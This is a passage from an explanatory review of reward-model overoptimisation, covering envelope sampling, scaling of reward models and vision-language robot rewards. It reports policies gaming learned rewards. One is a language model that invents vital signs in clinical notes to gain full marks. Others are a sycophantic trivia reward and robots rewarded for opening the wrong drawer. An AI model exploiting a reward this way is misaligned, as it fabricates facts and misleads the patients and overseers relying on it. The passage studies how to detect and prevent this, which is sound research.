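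Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. By the fourth round this meant four times as many comparisons as in the first, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data. However, a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, also prevented the collapse at high divergence, although this variant had only four seeds. The choice of answers shown to the labeller therefore mattered even when the number of comparisons stayed the same.

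Wolf and colleagues also compared the small reward model's scores with the labeller's as training progressed. The scores grew more alike as the policy's answers approached those in the labelled data, then diverged again as training moved the policy past them. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first.

Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model was receiving new labels. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting model and its final model led to steady improvement, but runs with the worst seeds did not recover.

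This may help explain the 50 failed rounds on the robots, since Tien and colleagues also continued from the previous policy. But Ibarz and colleagues did the same in Atari with better results, so continuing from an old policy doesn't always lead to failure. The language models were very small by current standards, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models. Wolf and colleagues found that larger reward models made most variants work better.

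### Envelope sampling

Each round of repeated collection requires new labels and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs an expert should label if there is only one round of labelling before the final training. They call their answer envelope sampling.

The difficulty appears in an example where a starting policy produces a good output 98% of the time and two bad outputs, A and B, 1% of the time each. The learned reward overrates both bad outputs, A more than B. The table gives the probability of each output under the starting policy, the policy trained on the learned reward at β = 10, and the envelope distribution explained below.

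| Output | True reward | Learned reward | Starting policy | Optimised policy | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0.4% | 33% |
| A | −1 | 1.0 | 1% | 98.9% | 33% |
| B | −1 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.7% | 33% |

Twenty labels on the starting policy's outputs have only an 18% chance of including B. Twenty on the optimised policy's outputs will almost certainly include A but have only a 12% chance of including B. If the engineer corrects the score for A and trains again, B makes up 60% of the new policy's outputs, so a second round of labels would include B. Repeated collection can thus find the errors one at a time, starting with the most overrated behaviour, while envelope sampling is meant to find them all at once.

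The method has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the current learned reward. Write q for the probability it gives to a particular output.
2. Decide how wrong the learned reward might be. One limit, M, is the largest standard deviation that the necessary corrections could have over the optimised policy's outputs. The other, S, is the largest possible gap between any two corrections.
3. For each output, find the highest probability that training could give it under any reward within these limits. This is the output's ceiling.
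4. Choose outputs for labelling with probabilities proportional to their ceilings, and use the labels to correct the learned reward.
5. Train the starting policy again, on the corrected reward.

The ceiling has a simple formula. The change that favours an output most is to raise its score alone, by some amount σ, and leave all other scores as they are. Under the exponential tilt this multiplies the output's odds by exp(βσ), so

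ceiling = q / (q + (1 − q) exp(−βσ)).

Raising one score by σ gives corrections with a variance of σ²q(1 − q), which must not exceed M². The largest allowed σ is therefore the smaller of M/√(q(1 − q)) and S. In the table, M is 1 and S is 2, so σ is 2 for every output. Since exp(−20) is about two billionths, all three ceilings are almost exactly 1, and the envelope gives each output a third of the labels.

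Choosing outputs to label in proportion to their ceilings minimises the worst-case coverage factor in the regret bound. For any way of choosing outputs, this worst-case factor is the largest ratio of an output's ceiling to its chance of selection. The largest ratio can't be smaller than the average ratio, weighted by chance of selection, which equals the sum of the ceilings. Proportional selection achieves this minimum because it gives every output the same ratio. In the table, the worst-case factor is 3 for the envelope, 100 for the starting policy and 227 for the optimised policy.

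The envelope also helps with the opposite error, in which the learned reward underrates good outputs. An optimised policy avoids these outputs, so labels on its behaviour would rarely reveal the error. The envelope gives these outputs a larger share of the labels.

Calculating the envelope is easier than sampling from it. The simplest sampling method is to draw outputs from the optimised policy and accept each one with probability proportional to its ceiling divided by q. Most draws are rejected if βS is large, and in the table's example the method would accept about one output in 160 million. Dandapanthula and colleagues also show that a policy trained with a suitable bonus for rare outputs samples from the envelope directly. They tested this on small problems where they could list every possible output, but not on a language model writing full text.

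### Invented vital signs and sycophantic answers

In the main experiment, a language model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model scored the notes for completeness, with points for each of nine elements, including vital signs. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The note gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and other figures, and it received full marks.

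The original model made up at least three vital signs in only 1.6% of its notes. The researchers used a larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as the true reward and had it assess just eight notes. A related model then rewrote the scoring instructions to fix the disagreements it found. The researchers trained the note writer on the revised scores and repeated the whole procedure with three seeds.

The share of new notes with at least three invented vital signs rose to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model and fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with the original model's notes and rose to 0.658 with the envelope's. Both revised sets of instructions discouraged invention, but the set based on envelope notes gave invented numbers the lowest possible score, while the other set only reduced the score.

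The size of the effect is uncertain. Each percentage comes from 192 notes, and 26 of the 38 notes behind the 19.8% came from a single seed. The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 41 percentage points. An earlier version of the experiment, with other models and one seed, gave a similar result of 17.4% against 0.2%, from 1,600 notes per condition. In both versions, a language model supplied the true reward instead of physicians.

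The second experiment uses the trivia questions again, where optimising the sycophantic reward had raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The 58 questions had two possible answers each, so there were 116 answers to label. For each answer they labelled, the researchers replaced the learned reward with the true one. They then calculated the new error rate exactly.

The error rate was still 33.5% after 256 draws from the original model, but 2.1% after 256 draws from the envelope, which is lower than before any optimisation. Collecting a label for every answer took more than 14,000 draws from the original model and about 450 from the envelope. The wrong answers are the ones that need correcting, and they make up half of the envelope's draws but are rare in the original model's.

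The difference in the number of draws overstates how much expert time is saved, because a repeated answer only needs to be labelled once. With 58 different answers labelled, the error rate was 36.9% when the answers came from the original model and 19.4% when they came from the envelope. Once all 116 are labelled, the source of the answers makes no difference.

A simpler alternative is to label the optimised policy's outputs, as in repeated collection. In the clinical task this worked about as well as the envelope. After 64 training updates, 1 of 192 notes contained at least three invented vital signs with this alternative, compared with 4 with the envelope and 29 with labels on the original model's notes. The two better methods had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common, because the researchers set S so that the sampler would accept about 80% of the optimised policy's outputs. On the trivia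 questions the alternative did only slightly worse than the envelope, with an error rate of 4.8% after 256 draws.

The envelope had a large advantage only in a simulation where the learned reward overrated four bad outputs by very different amounts. In that simulation, 64 labels on the optimised policy's outputs corrected the most overrated one but left most of the regret, while 64 envelope labels removed almost all of it. The envelope also uses labels on rare outputs that turn out to be harmless, so it needed more labels when there were more such outputs.

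The guarantee depends on assumptions that an engineer can rarely check. The true reward and the corrected reward must lie within the limits M and S, and the final training must be close to an exact tilt. In the simulation, the researchers used the true reward to set the limits. The labels must also lead to a good correction, which is far from certain when a model rewrites a set of instructions after seeing eight notes.

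None of these experiments involved a robot. The method needs the probability of each complete output, which a language model provides directly, but the probability of a robot's trajectory also depends on how the environment responds. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot uses its training data to identify which features of the task are still underspecified, then asks a person to compare trajectories chosen to clarify those features. In the spoon example, −d and −|d| agree on all 171 comparisons between runs in front of the mouth, but a single comparison between one of these runs and a run that ends 30 centimetres behind the head would distinguish them.

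## Why more comparisons or a larger model may not help

The usual ways to improve a machine-learning model are to give it more data and make it larger. Tien and colleagues tried both in their robot tasks. For each task, they trained reward models on 780, 7,140 and 52,326 error-free comparisons and tested them on 1,770 held-out pairs. Where a table cell has three numbers, they are in order of dataset size.

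| Task | Test accuracy | True return | Success rate | True return, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.939 / 0.962 / 0.966 | −13.3 / −11.9 / −42.7 | 0.040 / 0.053 / 0.100 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.891 / 0.960 / 0.976 | −153.0 / −45.4 / −27.4 | 0.057 / 0.437 / 0.603 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 0.869 / 0.918 / 0.928 | −56.6 / −68.0 / −47.2 | 0.000 / 0.003 / 0.013 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.921 / 0.937 / 0.943 | −5,496 / −6,272 / −747 | none defined | 179 |

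The reward models became more accurate with every increase in data. In Reacher, the model misordered about 108 test pairs with the smallest dataset and about 60 with the largest, yet the policy trained on the most accurate model had by far the lowest return. In feeding, more data raised the success rate from 6% to 60%, but the return stayed negative. The scratching robot almost never succeeded with any dataset. In Lunar Lander, the largest dataset gave the best result, but it was still more than 900 points below that of the policy trained on the true reward.

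The learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one at all three sizes and in all four tasks. The largest dataset corrected this only in HalfCheetah.

Each average covers only three training runs. If dataset size had no effect, the largest of the three datasets would still have a one in three chance of giving the lowest return. The Reacher average of −42.7 could come from three similar runs, or from two runs at −13.3 and one at about −101. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and weight decay on the middle dataset only, so these settings may have suited the other two less well.

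The improvement in feeding is more certain. With 780 comparisons, no run can have succeeded more than 17% of the time, while with 7,140 at least one run must have reached 43%. The later rise from 44% to 60% could be luck, because a single run that switches from failure to success can change the average by up to 33 percentage points.

### Many pairs from few runs

The three datasets contain every possible pair among 40, 120 and 324 trajectories. Since n trajectories form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the number of labels grows roughly with the square of the number of trajectories. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the number of labels increased 67-fold, while the number of trajectories increased only 8-fold.

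Most of the extra labels were redundant. An error-free labeller's labels all follow from one ranking, and a ranking of 324 runs contains only about 2,240 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders). The smallest dataset contains about 159 bits by the same calculation, so the information grew about 14-fold. Hwang and colleagues point out that a comparison conveys at most one bit, so 52,326 comparisons could convey up to 52,326 bits. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, would find the whole ranking of 324 runs with at most 2,405 comparisons.

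More labels reduce sampling error, the error from having only a finite sample of comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, this error shrinks with the square root of their number, so 67 times as many would make it about 8 times smaller. If they reuse the same runs, it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, here by a factor of 2.8.

More comparisons between the same runs don't improve coverage. Suppose a noisy expert overshoots the patient's mouth in one run out of a thousand. A set of 40 runs has a 4% chance of containing an overshoot, and a set of 324 has a 28% chance. If one of the 324 runs overshoots, it appears in 323 comparisons, but they all involve the same movement. If each of the 52,326 comparisons had used two new runs, the dataset would have contained about 105 different overshoots. But if the expert never produces some behaviour, such as holding the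 spoon behind the patient's head, even that dataset would contain no example of it.

Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in the development of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. Its developers asked people to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers give 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled these pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training update and averaged their losses. In the robot experiments, however, accuracy on new runs was about as high as on the training runs, so overfitting to individual runs can't explain the failures.

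*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) separates variety from quantity more directly. It compares reward models trained on many mathematics questions with a few solutions each to reward models trained on fewer questions with 40 solutions each. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both give 55,000 solutions. At equal size, the datasets with more questions produced better reward models. The advantage grew when the reward model chose from more candidate answers, which is stronger optimisation.

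Gao and colleagues checked whether their reward models had trained for too few steps. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the true reward after optimisation, but going once through four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Comparing all pairs isn't always wasteful, though. Aouad and colleagues do it in their proof that the achievable gain grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which for M = 52,326 almost exactly matches the robot dataset. In their theory, choosing among m known answers gains at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations of the true reward. That is 3.4 for 324 answers and 4.8 for the 104,652 answers that the same number of comparisons could include if none were repeated. Variety therefore matters only moderately when the policy chooses among answers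 that someone has compared. But a robot can do things that nobody has compared, and the reward model still has to score them.

### When the labels are wrong

The labels in these experiments were correct. Tien and colleagues also tested four kinds of simulated error separately, using labellers that Lee and colleagues had designed. The first labeller chooses at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives for the true reward. It picks the worse run 27% of the time when the total rewards differ by 1 and 5% of the time when they differ by 3, so most of its mistakes are between runs of similar quality. The second is short-sighted. It multiplies the reward at each step by 0.99 for every step that remains, so the first step of a 200-step run counts 14% as much as the last. The third skips a pair when both runs fall below a certain quality, and the fourth flips one label in ten.

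The reward models trained with random choices or skipped pairs were at least as accurate on the test set as the one trained on perfect labels, but they led to far worse policies. Skipping pairs introduces no false labels, but it may be harmful because it removes comparisons between poor attempts, which a policy needs when it starts to learn.

The random labeller is more puzzling because the Bradley-Terry loss assumes exactly this kind of labeller, so with enough data and good coverage the labeller's mistakes should average out. Flipped labels fit the model less well. If one label in ten is flipped, the loss for a clearly unequal pair is lowest when the model gives the better run a 90% probability of being preferred, which requires a score difference of log 9, or about 2.2. But if A scores 2.2 more than B and B scores 2.2 more than C, then A scores 4.4 more than C, which gives a probability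 of 98.8%. No set of scores gives 90% for all three pairs, so training has to distort some of the score differences.

With noisy labels, the larger dataset gave worse results than the smaller one. The random labeller got 2.7% of the 7,140 comparisons wrong in the smaller dataset (about 195) and 2.9% of the 52,326 in the larger one (about 1,500). Each run was in 119 comparisons in the smaller dataset and 323 in the larger, so its place in the ranking should have been more certain with more data, even at the same error rate. Aouad and colleagues prove this for a simple method that scores each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins, showing that the error in this score shrinks as the number of answers grows.

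Tien and colleagues don't explain why the opposite happened. Judging by their list of KL estimates, the task seems to have been Reacher. The policy had also done worse on Reacher with the largest dataset when all labels were correct, so noise may not be the only cause. The estimates don't settle the cause either, because noise moved the policy further from the labelled runs with the middle dataset, raising the estimate from 6.8 to 8.9, but lowered the estimate from 7.4 to 6.7 with the largest.

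Distractors made the effect of noise worse. In the feeding task, noise raised the KL estimate from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors in the inputs, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. Performance was poor when noise and distractors occurred together. A likely reason is that the reward model also learns to fit the wrong labels, and each distractor is another input it can use to do so.

In one version of Aouad and colleagues' language-model experiment, 33.6% of the labels were wrong, more than ten times the rate in the robot dataset, yet the peak true reward still rose with √log M. Their comparisons were far more varied than those in the robot dataset. They took 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, used each answer in only one pair, and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. Their 300,000 comparisons therefore involved 600,000 answers, while the robot dataset had about 160 comparisons for every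 run. They also stopped optimising at the best point for each reward model, so a later collapse would not have affected their results.

How errors are distributed can matter as much as how common they are. If three labellers each err independently on 10% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong on 10%. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated walking and running robots trained with 10% to 40% wrong labels, using five training runs per setting. In some settings, a leading method for filtering out bad labels did much worse when the errors depended on what the robot did than when they were random. In most settings, a method with no filter did better. However, for one walking robot, errors that depended on the size of its torques were easier to filter out than random flips.

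### Larger networks for the robot tasks

A network that is too small can't represent the true reward, however good its data. Tien and colleagues tested whether this was the problem by replacing their reward network, which had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, with networks of three or four layers of 256 units. In Reacher, the three-layer network has about 135,000 parameters, 13 times as many as the original.

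Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case in which the policy kept improving as the reward network grew. In Reacher with the largest dataset, increasing the network's size helped at first, but the largest network did worse than the smallest. With 780 comparisons, larger networks generally did worse. This is ordinary overfitting, and it was mostly visible in held-out accuracy.

The Reacher result with 52,326 comparisons is harder to explain. A larger network can represent the correct reward more closely, but it can also represent more wrong rewards that match the correct one on the labelled runs. By one measure of the distance between reward functions, the three-layer network was closer to the true reward on the labelled runs but further from it on the new policy's runs. Adding a fourth layer raised the KL estimate from 22.2 to 88.9 in Reacher and from 4.7 to 9.9 in feeding. Performance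 in feeding kept improving, so moving further from the labelled runs isn't harmful in itself.

These networks also started from random weights, so a larger one was more flexible but had no more knowledge of spoons or arms. Large language models first train on huge amounts of text, so making them larger increases their knowledge as well as their flexibility.

### Scaling reward models for language

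The classic evidence that scale helps comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons and optimised a language model against each. Larger reward models led to a higher peak in true reward. For reinforcement learning, they fitted true reward with the curve d(a − b·log d), where d is the distance from the starting policy. As the reward model grew, a hardly changed and b fell smoothly. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b lets the policy move further before the true reward starts to fall, but doesn't prevent the fall.

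More data also helped reward models of every size, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they did little better than chance. Beyond that point, the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, but found only weak support for this. Their results don't cover how labels differ from what people want, because another reward model supplied the labels.

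In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as labels. Some of their tests included well-written answers that were wrong, incomplete or off topic, the kind a policy may produce when it exploits a reward model. On these tests, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with verifiable answers, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, neither more data nor larger models brought a clear gain, partly because some of these tests favour a particular style, such as longer answers, while the reward models became more neutral about style as they grew.

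The first of these results is the best argument that scale can correct errors a policy would exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from too little training data. Their data also became more varied as it grew, since new pairs came from new questions and writers. The source of the data mattered too. On a common reward-model test, models trained on 800,000 pairs scored 84.4 with data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data.

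Other results are mixed. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss falls as a power law in both model size and computation, with an almost perfect fit. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of reward models, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions with 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, improved steadily from 7 to 32 billion parameters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding more uncurated comparisons hardly improved the reward model, while adding curated ones continued to help. These results all measure how well reward models judge, not what happens when a policy optimises their scores.

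In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a story writer with 4 billion parameters. Their reward models were language models, or judges, that read two stories and named the better one. A larger model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, acted as the true reward. The researchers rated the stories on an Elo scale. With judges that gave only a verdict, the writer's peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already larger than the policy. With judges that reasoned first, the peak rating fell slightly, from 1,507 with 8 billion parameters to 1,451 with 14 billion.

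Training a judge for longer didn't always help either. One reasoning judge agreed with the true reward on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the earlier version produced the better writer. Each experiment used only one seed. A high rating also doesn't guarantee good stories. In one setting with a verdict-only judge and a writer of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the writer's highest-rated version began with the same line.

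Part of the disagreement with the robot results comes from whether performance is measured at its peak or at the end of training. In a separate comparison by Raychev and colleagues, a reasoning judge trained on the true reward's labels took the writer to a peak rating of 803, higher than the same judge did without that training. By the end of the run, the rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 that the writer reached with the untrained judge. Training the judge therefore appears to help if the run is stopped at the peak, but to hurt if only the final rating is considered. Tien and colleagues measured their policies after a fixed million steps, and some of their larger datasets and networks may have produced a better policy before then.

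Stopping training at the peak requires access to the true reward, which an engineer normally doesn't have. Differences in training length can't explain why Reacher did worse with more data, since every policy there trained for the same number of steps. Three seeds are too few to tell whether that decline, or the one with the largest network, would recur. A more informative experiment would keep the number of comparisons at 52,326, vary the number of runs behind them from 324 to 104,652, and train enough policies at each setting to measure the spread. It would show how much of the problem comes from reusing the same few runs and how much from behaviour that a noisy expert never produces.

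## Large visual reward models that reward acting on the wrong object

Unlike the small networks of Tien and colleagues, most robot reward models of 2026 start from vision-language models, which can already recognise many objects and actions. They score a camera video against a written instruction, and can do this for tasks that weren't in their robot data. Such a model may still fail to identify which of two drawers an instruction refers to, and training a robot on its scores then makes the robot open the wrong one more often.

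### Scoring a video against an instruction

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to score videos of finished robot runs from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed by the end of the video, a 3 means the robot made good progress but missed a major requirement, and a 5 means the final scene meets every requirement. The training set contained about 45,000 scored examples from many kinds of robot.

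Public robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations, and a reward model trained only on successes doesn't learn to give anything less than a 5. The researchers therefore created failures from successful recordings by cutting some short, so that the task was unfinished, and pairing others with a new instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot should get a 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot. Without these artificial failures, the smaller version's average error on a benchmark of 2,831 human-checked examples was 1.45 points instead of 0.85.

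A language model checked the artificial labels, and its guidelines were unclear about wrong objects. One rule listed a wrong object as an example of an error that deserves a 3. Another required the checker to reject examples in which the named object didn't match the one in the video. Both rules may have left fewer examples in which handling the wrong object earned the lowest score.

The larger version had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models in the comparison. On a real robot arm, training on its scores raised the success rate from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. Training on a person's judgements gave 75% and 90% respectively. In simulation, the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's held-out accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Lee and colleagues concluded that held-out accuracy is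 a good guide to how useful a reward model will be. But the reward models they compared were one network at different stages of training, and they counted only successes, not what the robot did when it failed.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger dataset of over a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. Its reward model, Robometer, also builds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. For each frame of a video, it estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. It also predicts which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better.

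Progress labels are easy to produce for a demonstration, because progress can rise from 0 to 1 over the video. A failed run has no such labels, but it can still be used in a comparison, since a success is better than a failure at the same task. Other comparisons pair videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one. Robometer is trained to rank the matching video higher and give the other zero progress. The researchers also played parts of successful videos backwards to teach the model that progress can be undone.

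In scenes and camera views absent from its training data, Robometer picked the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs from different tasks. It may follow the instruction less closely than this figure suggests, because two tasks often differ in the action as well as the object, and recognising the action is then enough to pick the right video.

### Full marks for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller version of RoboReward by training a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The arm succeeded 20% of the time before training. After about 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. The researchers attributed the gap to RoboReward giving the top score of 5 to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. That score also ended the run, so the robot stopped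 before it had done the task.

The comparison put RoboReward at a disadvantage because it was designed to score finished runs. Here it had to give scores while the robot was still moving, and a single false 5 was enough to stop the run. But the same fault also appears when it scores finished runs. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that should have put an onion in a big pot but left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. The two versions of RoboReward scored this run 4 and 5. This is a single example, chosen to show the advantages of a competing model.

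False positives can ruin training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which the score from a vision-language model kept rising during training, although the robot never completed the task. An engineer who counted successes would have noticed this failure, but the problem is harder to notice if the robot gets better at the task while also learning the mistake.

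### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues found this failure in *CriticHack*. Their simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A run succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. If the run fails and the upper drawer has opened more than 20 millimetres further, it counts as a wrong-object failure. The researchers read the drawers' positions from the simulator, while the reward model received only the video and the instruction.

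They started with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements by refining it step by step. It had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2% of its runs. They then fine-tuned it for 5,040 runs. The reward was Robometer's estimate, at the last frame, of the probability that the task was complete. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows averages over five training runs per reward, each tested on the same 512 starting conditions.

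| Outcome | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on simulator's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's signal raised success by 13.9 points, and its effect on wrong-drawer failures was too small to distinguish from zero. Both groups of policies ended at about the same KL divergence from the starting policy, so the difference isn't because one group changed more.

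The evidence here is stronger than in the 2022 experiments, which had three training runs per condition. Luo and colleagues added three runs per reward to their original five, for a total of eight each. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in the Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to 4.1 points in the others. If the choice of reward made no difference, the chance that these two ranges would not overlap is less than 1 in 6,000.

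Whether training on Robometer helped depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. Let a success be worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a wrong-drawer failure −c. The training then changed the average true reward by 0.102 − 0.109c, which is negative if c is above about 0.94. An engineer who looks only at the success rate is assuming that c is zero, which may be reasonable if the drawers hold spoons but not if they hold medicines.

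Other versions of the experiment gave similar results. Training on the larger RoboReward model raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Robometer's recommended reward is more elaborate. It penalises the robot for each step, adds the estimated progress and ends the run once the probability of success passes 0.6. Training on this reward raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. In a separate set of drawer runs, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed the 0.6 threshold, compared with 73% of the successes.

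The researchers also started from a second policy, which earlier training had already exposed to both reward models. Its successes rose by 8.4 points and its wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. To trace these changes, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five training runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. The policy had mostly replaced ineffective movements with effective ones, some of them aimed at the wrong drawer.

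The effect also appeared on a real robot. The researchers built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer rates between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so it is fairly certain that the rate is higher with Robometer, but not how much higher.

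### Why the reward model looked accurate

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the terms used so far, it is held-out accuracy on pairs of one success and one failure.

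On the starting policy's runs, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. Between successes and other failures, it was 0.914. The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two:

A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. The starting policy had 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so λ is 72/424, or 0.17, and the formula gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

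The wrong-drawer runs have so little weight that they can hardly affect the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, and only 0.93 if it had scored them all below. In the experiment with the second starting policy, Robometer tended to score wrong-drawer failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 between them over all 20,992 test runs. The overall AUROC was still 0.813, although 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs were wrong-drawer failures.

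To test how Robometer used the instruction, the researchers rescored 3,584 stored videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, videos of either drawer opening averaged below 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not identify which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, though by a smaller margin, averaging 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

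### Why success rose as well

The success rate rose because ordinary failures scored so badly. Under the exponential tilt, a slight increase in optimisation changes the average of any quantity at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward. If the quantity is 1 for runs with a certain outcome and 0 for all others, its average is the outcome's share of the runs, and the rate is

share of the outcome × (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all runs).

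An outcome therefore becomes more frequent when its mean reward is above the mean for the runs it competes with, which in the drawer task are all the runs. Robometer gave successes a mean reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the mean for all runs was only 0.32 because ordinary failures averaged about 0.18. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore become more frequent, even though successes score slightly higher. Successes begin to grow at a rate of 0.172 × 0.32 = 0.055 and wrong-drawer failures at 0.141 × 0.29 = 0.041, or about three extra wrong-drawer failures for every four extra successes.

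Wrong-drawer failures would start to decline only once the mean score across all runs exceeded 0.61. If each outcome kept its mean score, successes would have to outnumber ordinary failures by more than ten to one for that to happen, and none of the trained policies came close.

The tilt also gives a rough estimate of the size of the change. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's runs until their average score rose as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over all eight training runs. Reweighting can only change how common existing behaviour is, while training also produces new behaviour. For another reward, the researchers predicted a gain of 33 points in success and measured 16, so the rule is better at predicting the direction of a change than its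 size.

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the average. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Counting successes would have exposed the problem, as it would in the nut-assembly task.

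### Predictions for stacked cubes

The rule depends only on runs of the starting policy, so researchers can use it to make predictions before any training. Luo and colleagues tested it on a task where a robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube lies nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and when the researchers swapped the cubes, the robot usually took whichever one was now in the same place. A wrong stack therefore replaces a correct one, so the rule has to compare these two outcomes with each other instead of with all runs.

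Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. Like the reward models that scored cubes by colour instead of size, it responded to the wrong property. With a nearly red decoy in the favoured position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and over three training runs they rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them.

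With the cubes swapped, the correct cube was in the favoured position, and the researchers predicted no increase in wrong stacks. Training on Robometer reduced them from 18% to zero. In another arrangement, the decoy was back in the favoured position but blue in half of the runs. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores, so wrong stacks scored lower on average than correct ones. The policy chose positions in much the same way whether or not the decoy was blue, so the researchers again predicted no increase, and wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero. The success rate reached at least 84% in both arrangements.

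### A check before training

*CriticHack* turns the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
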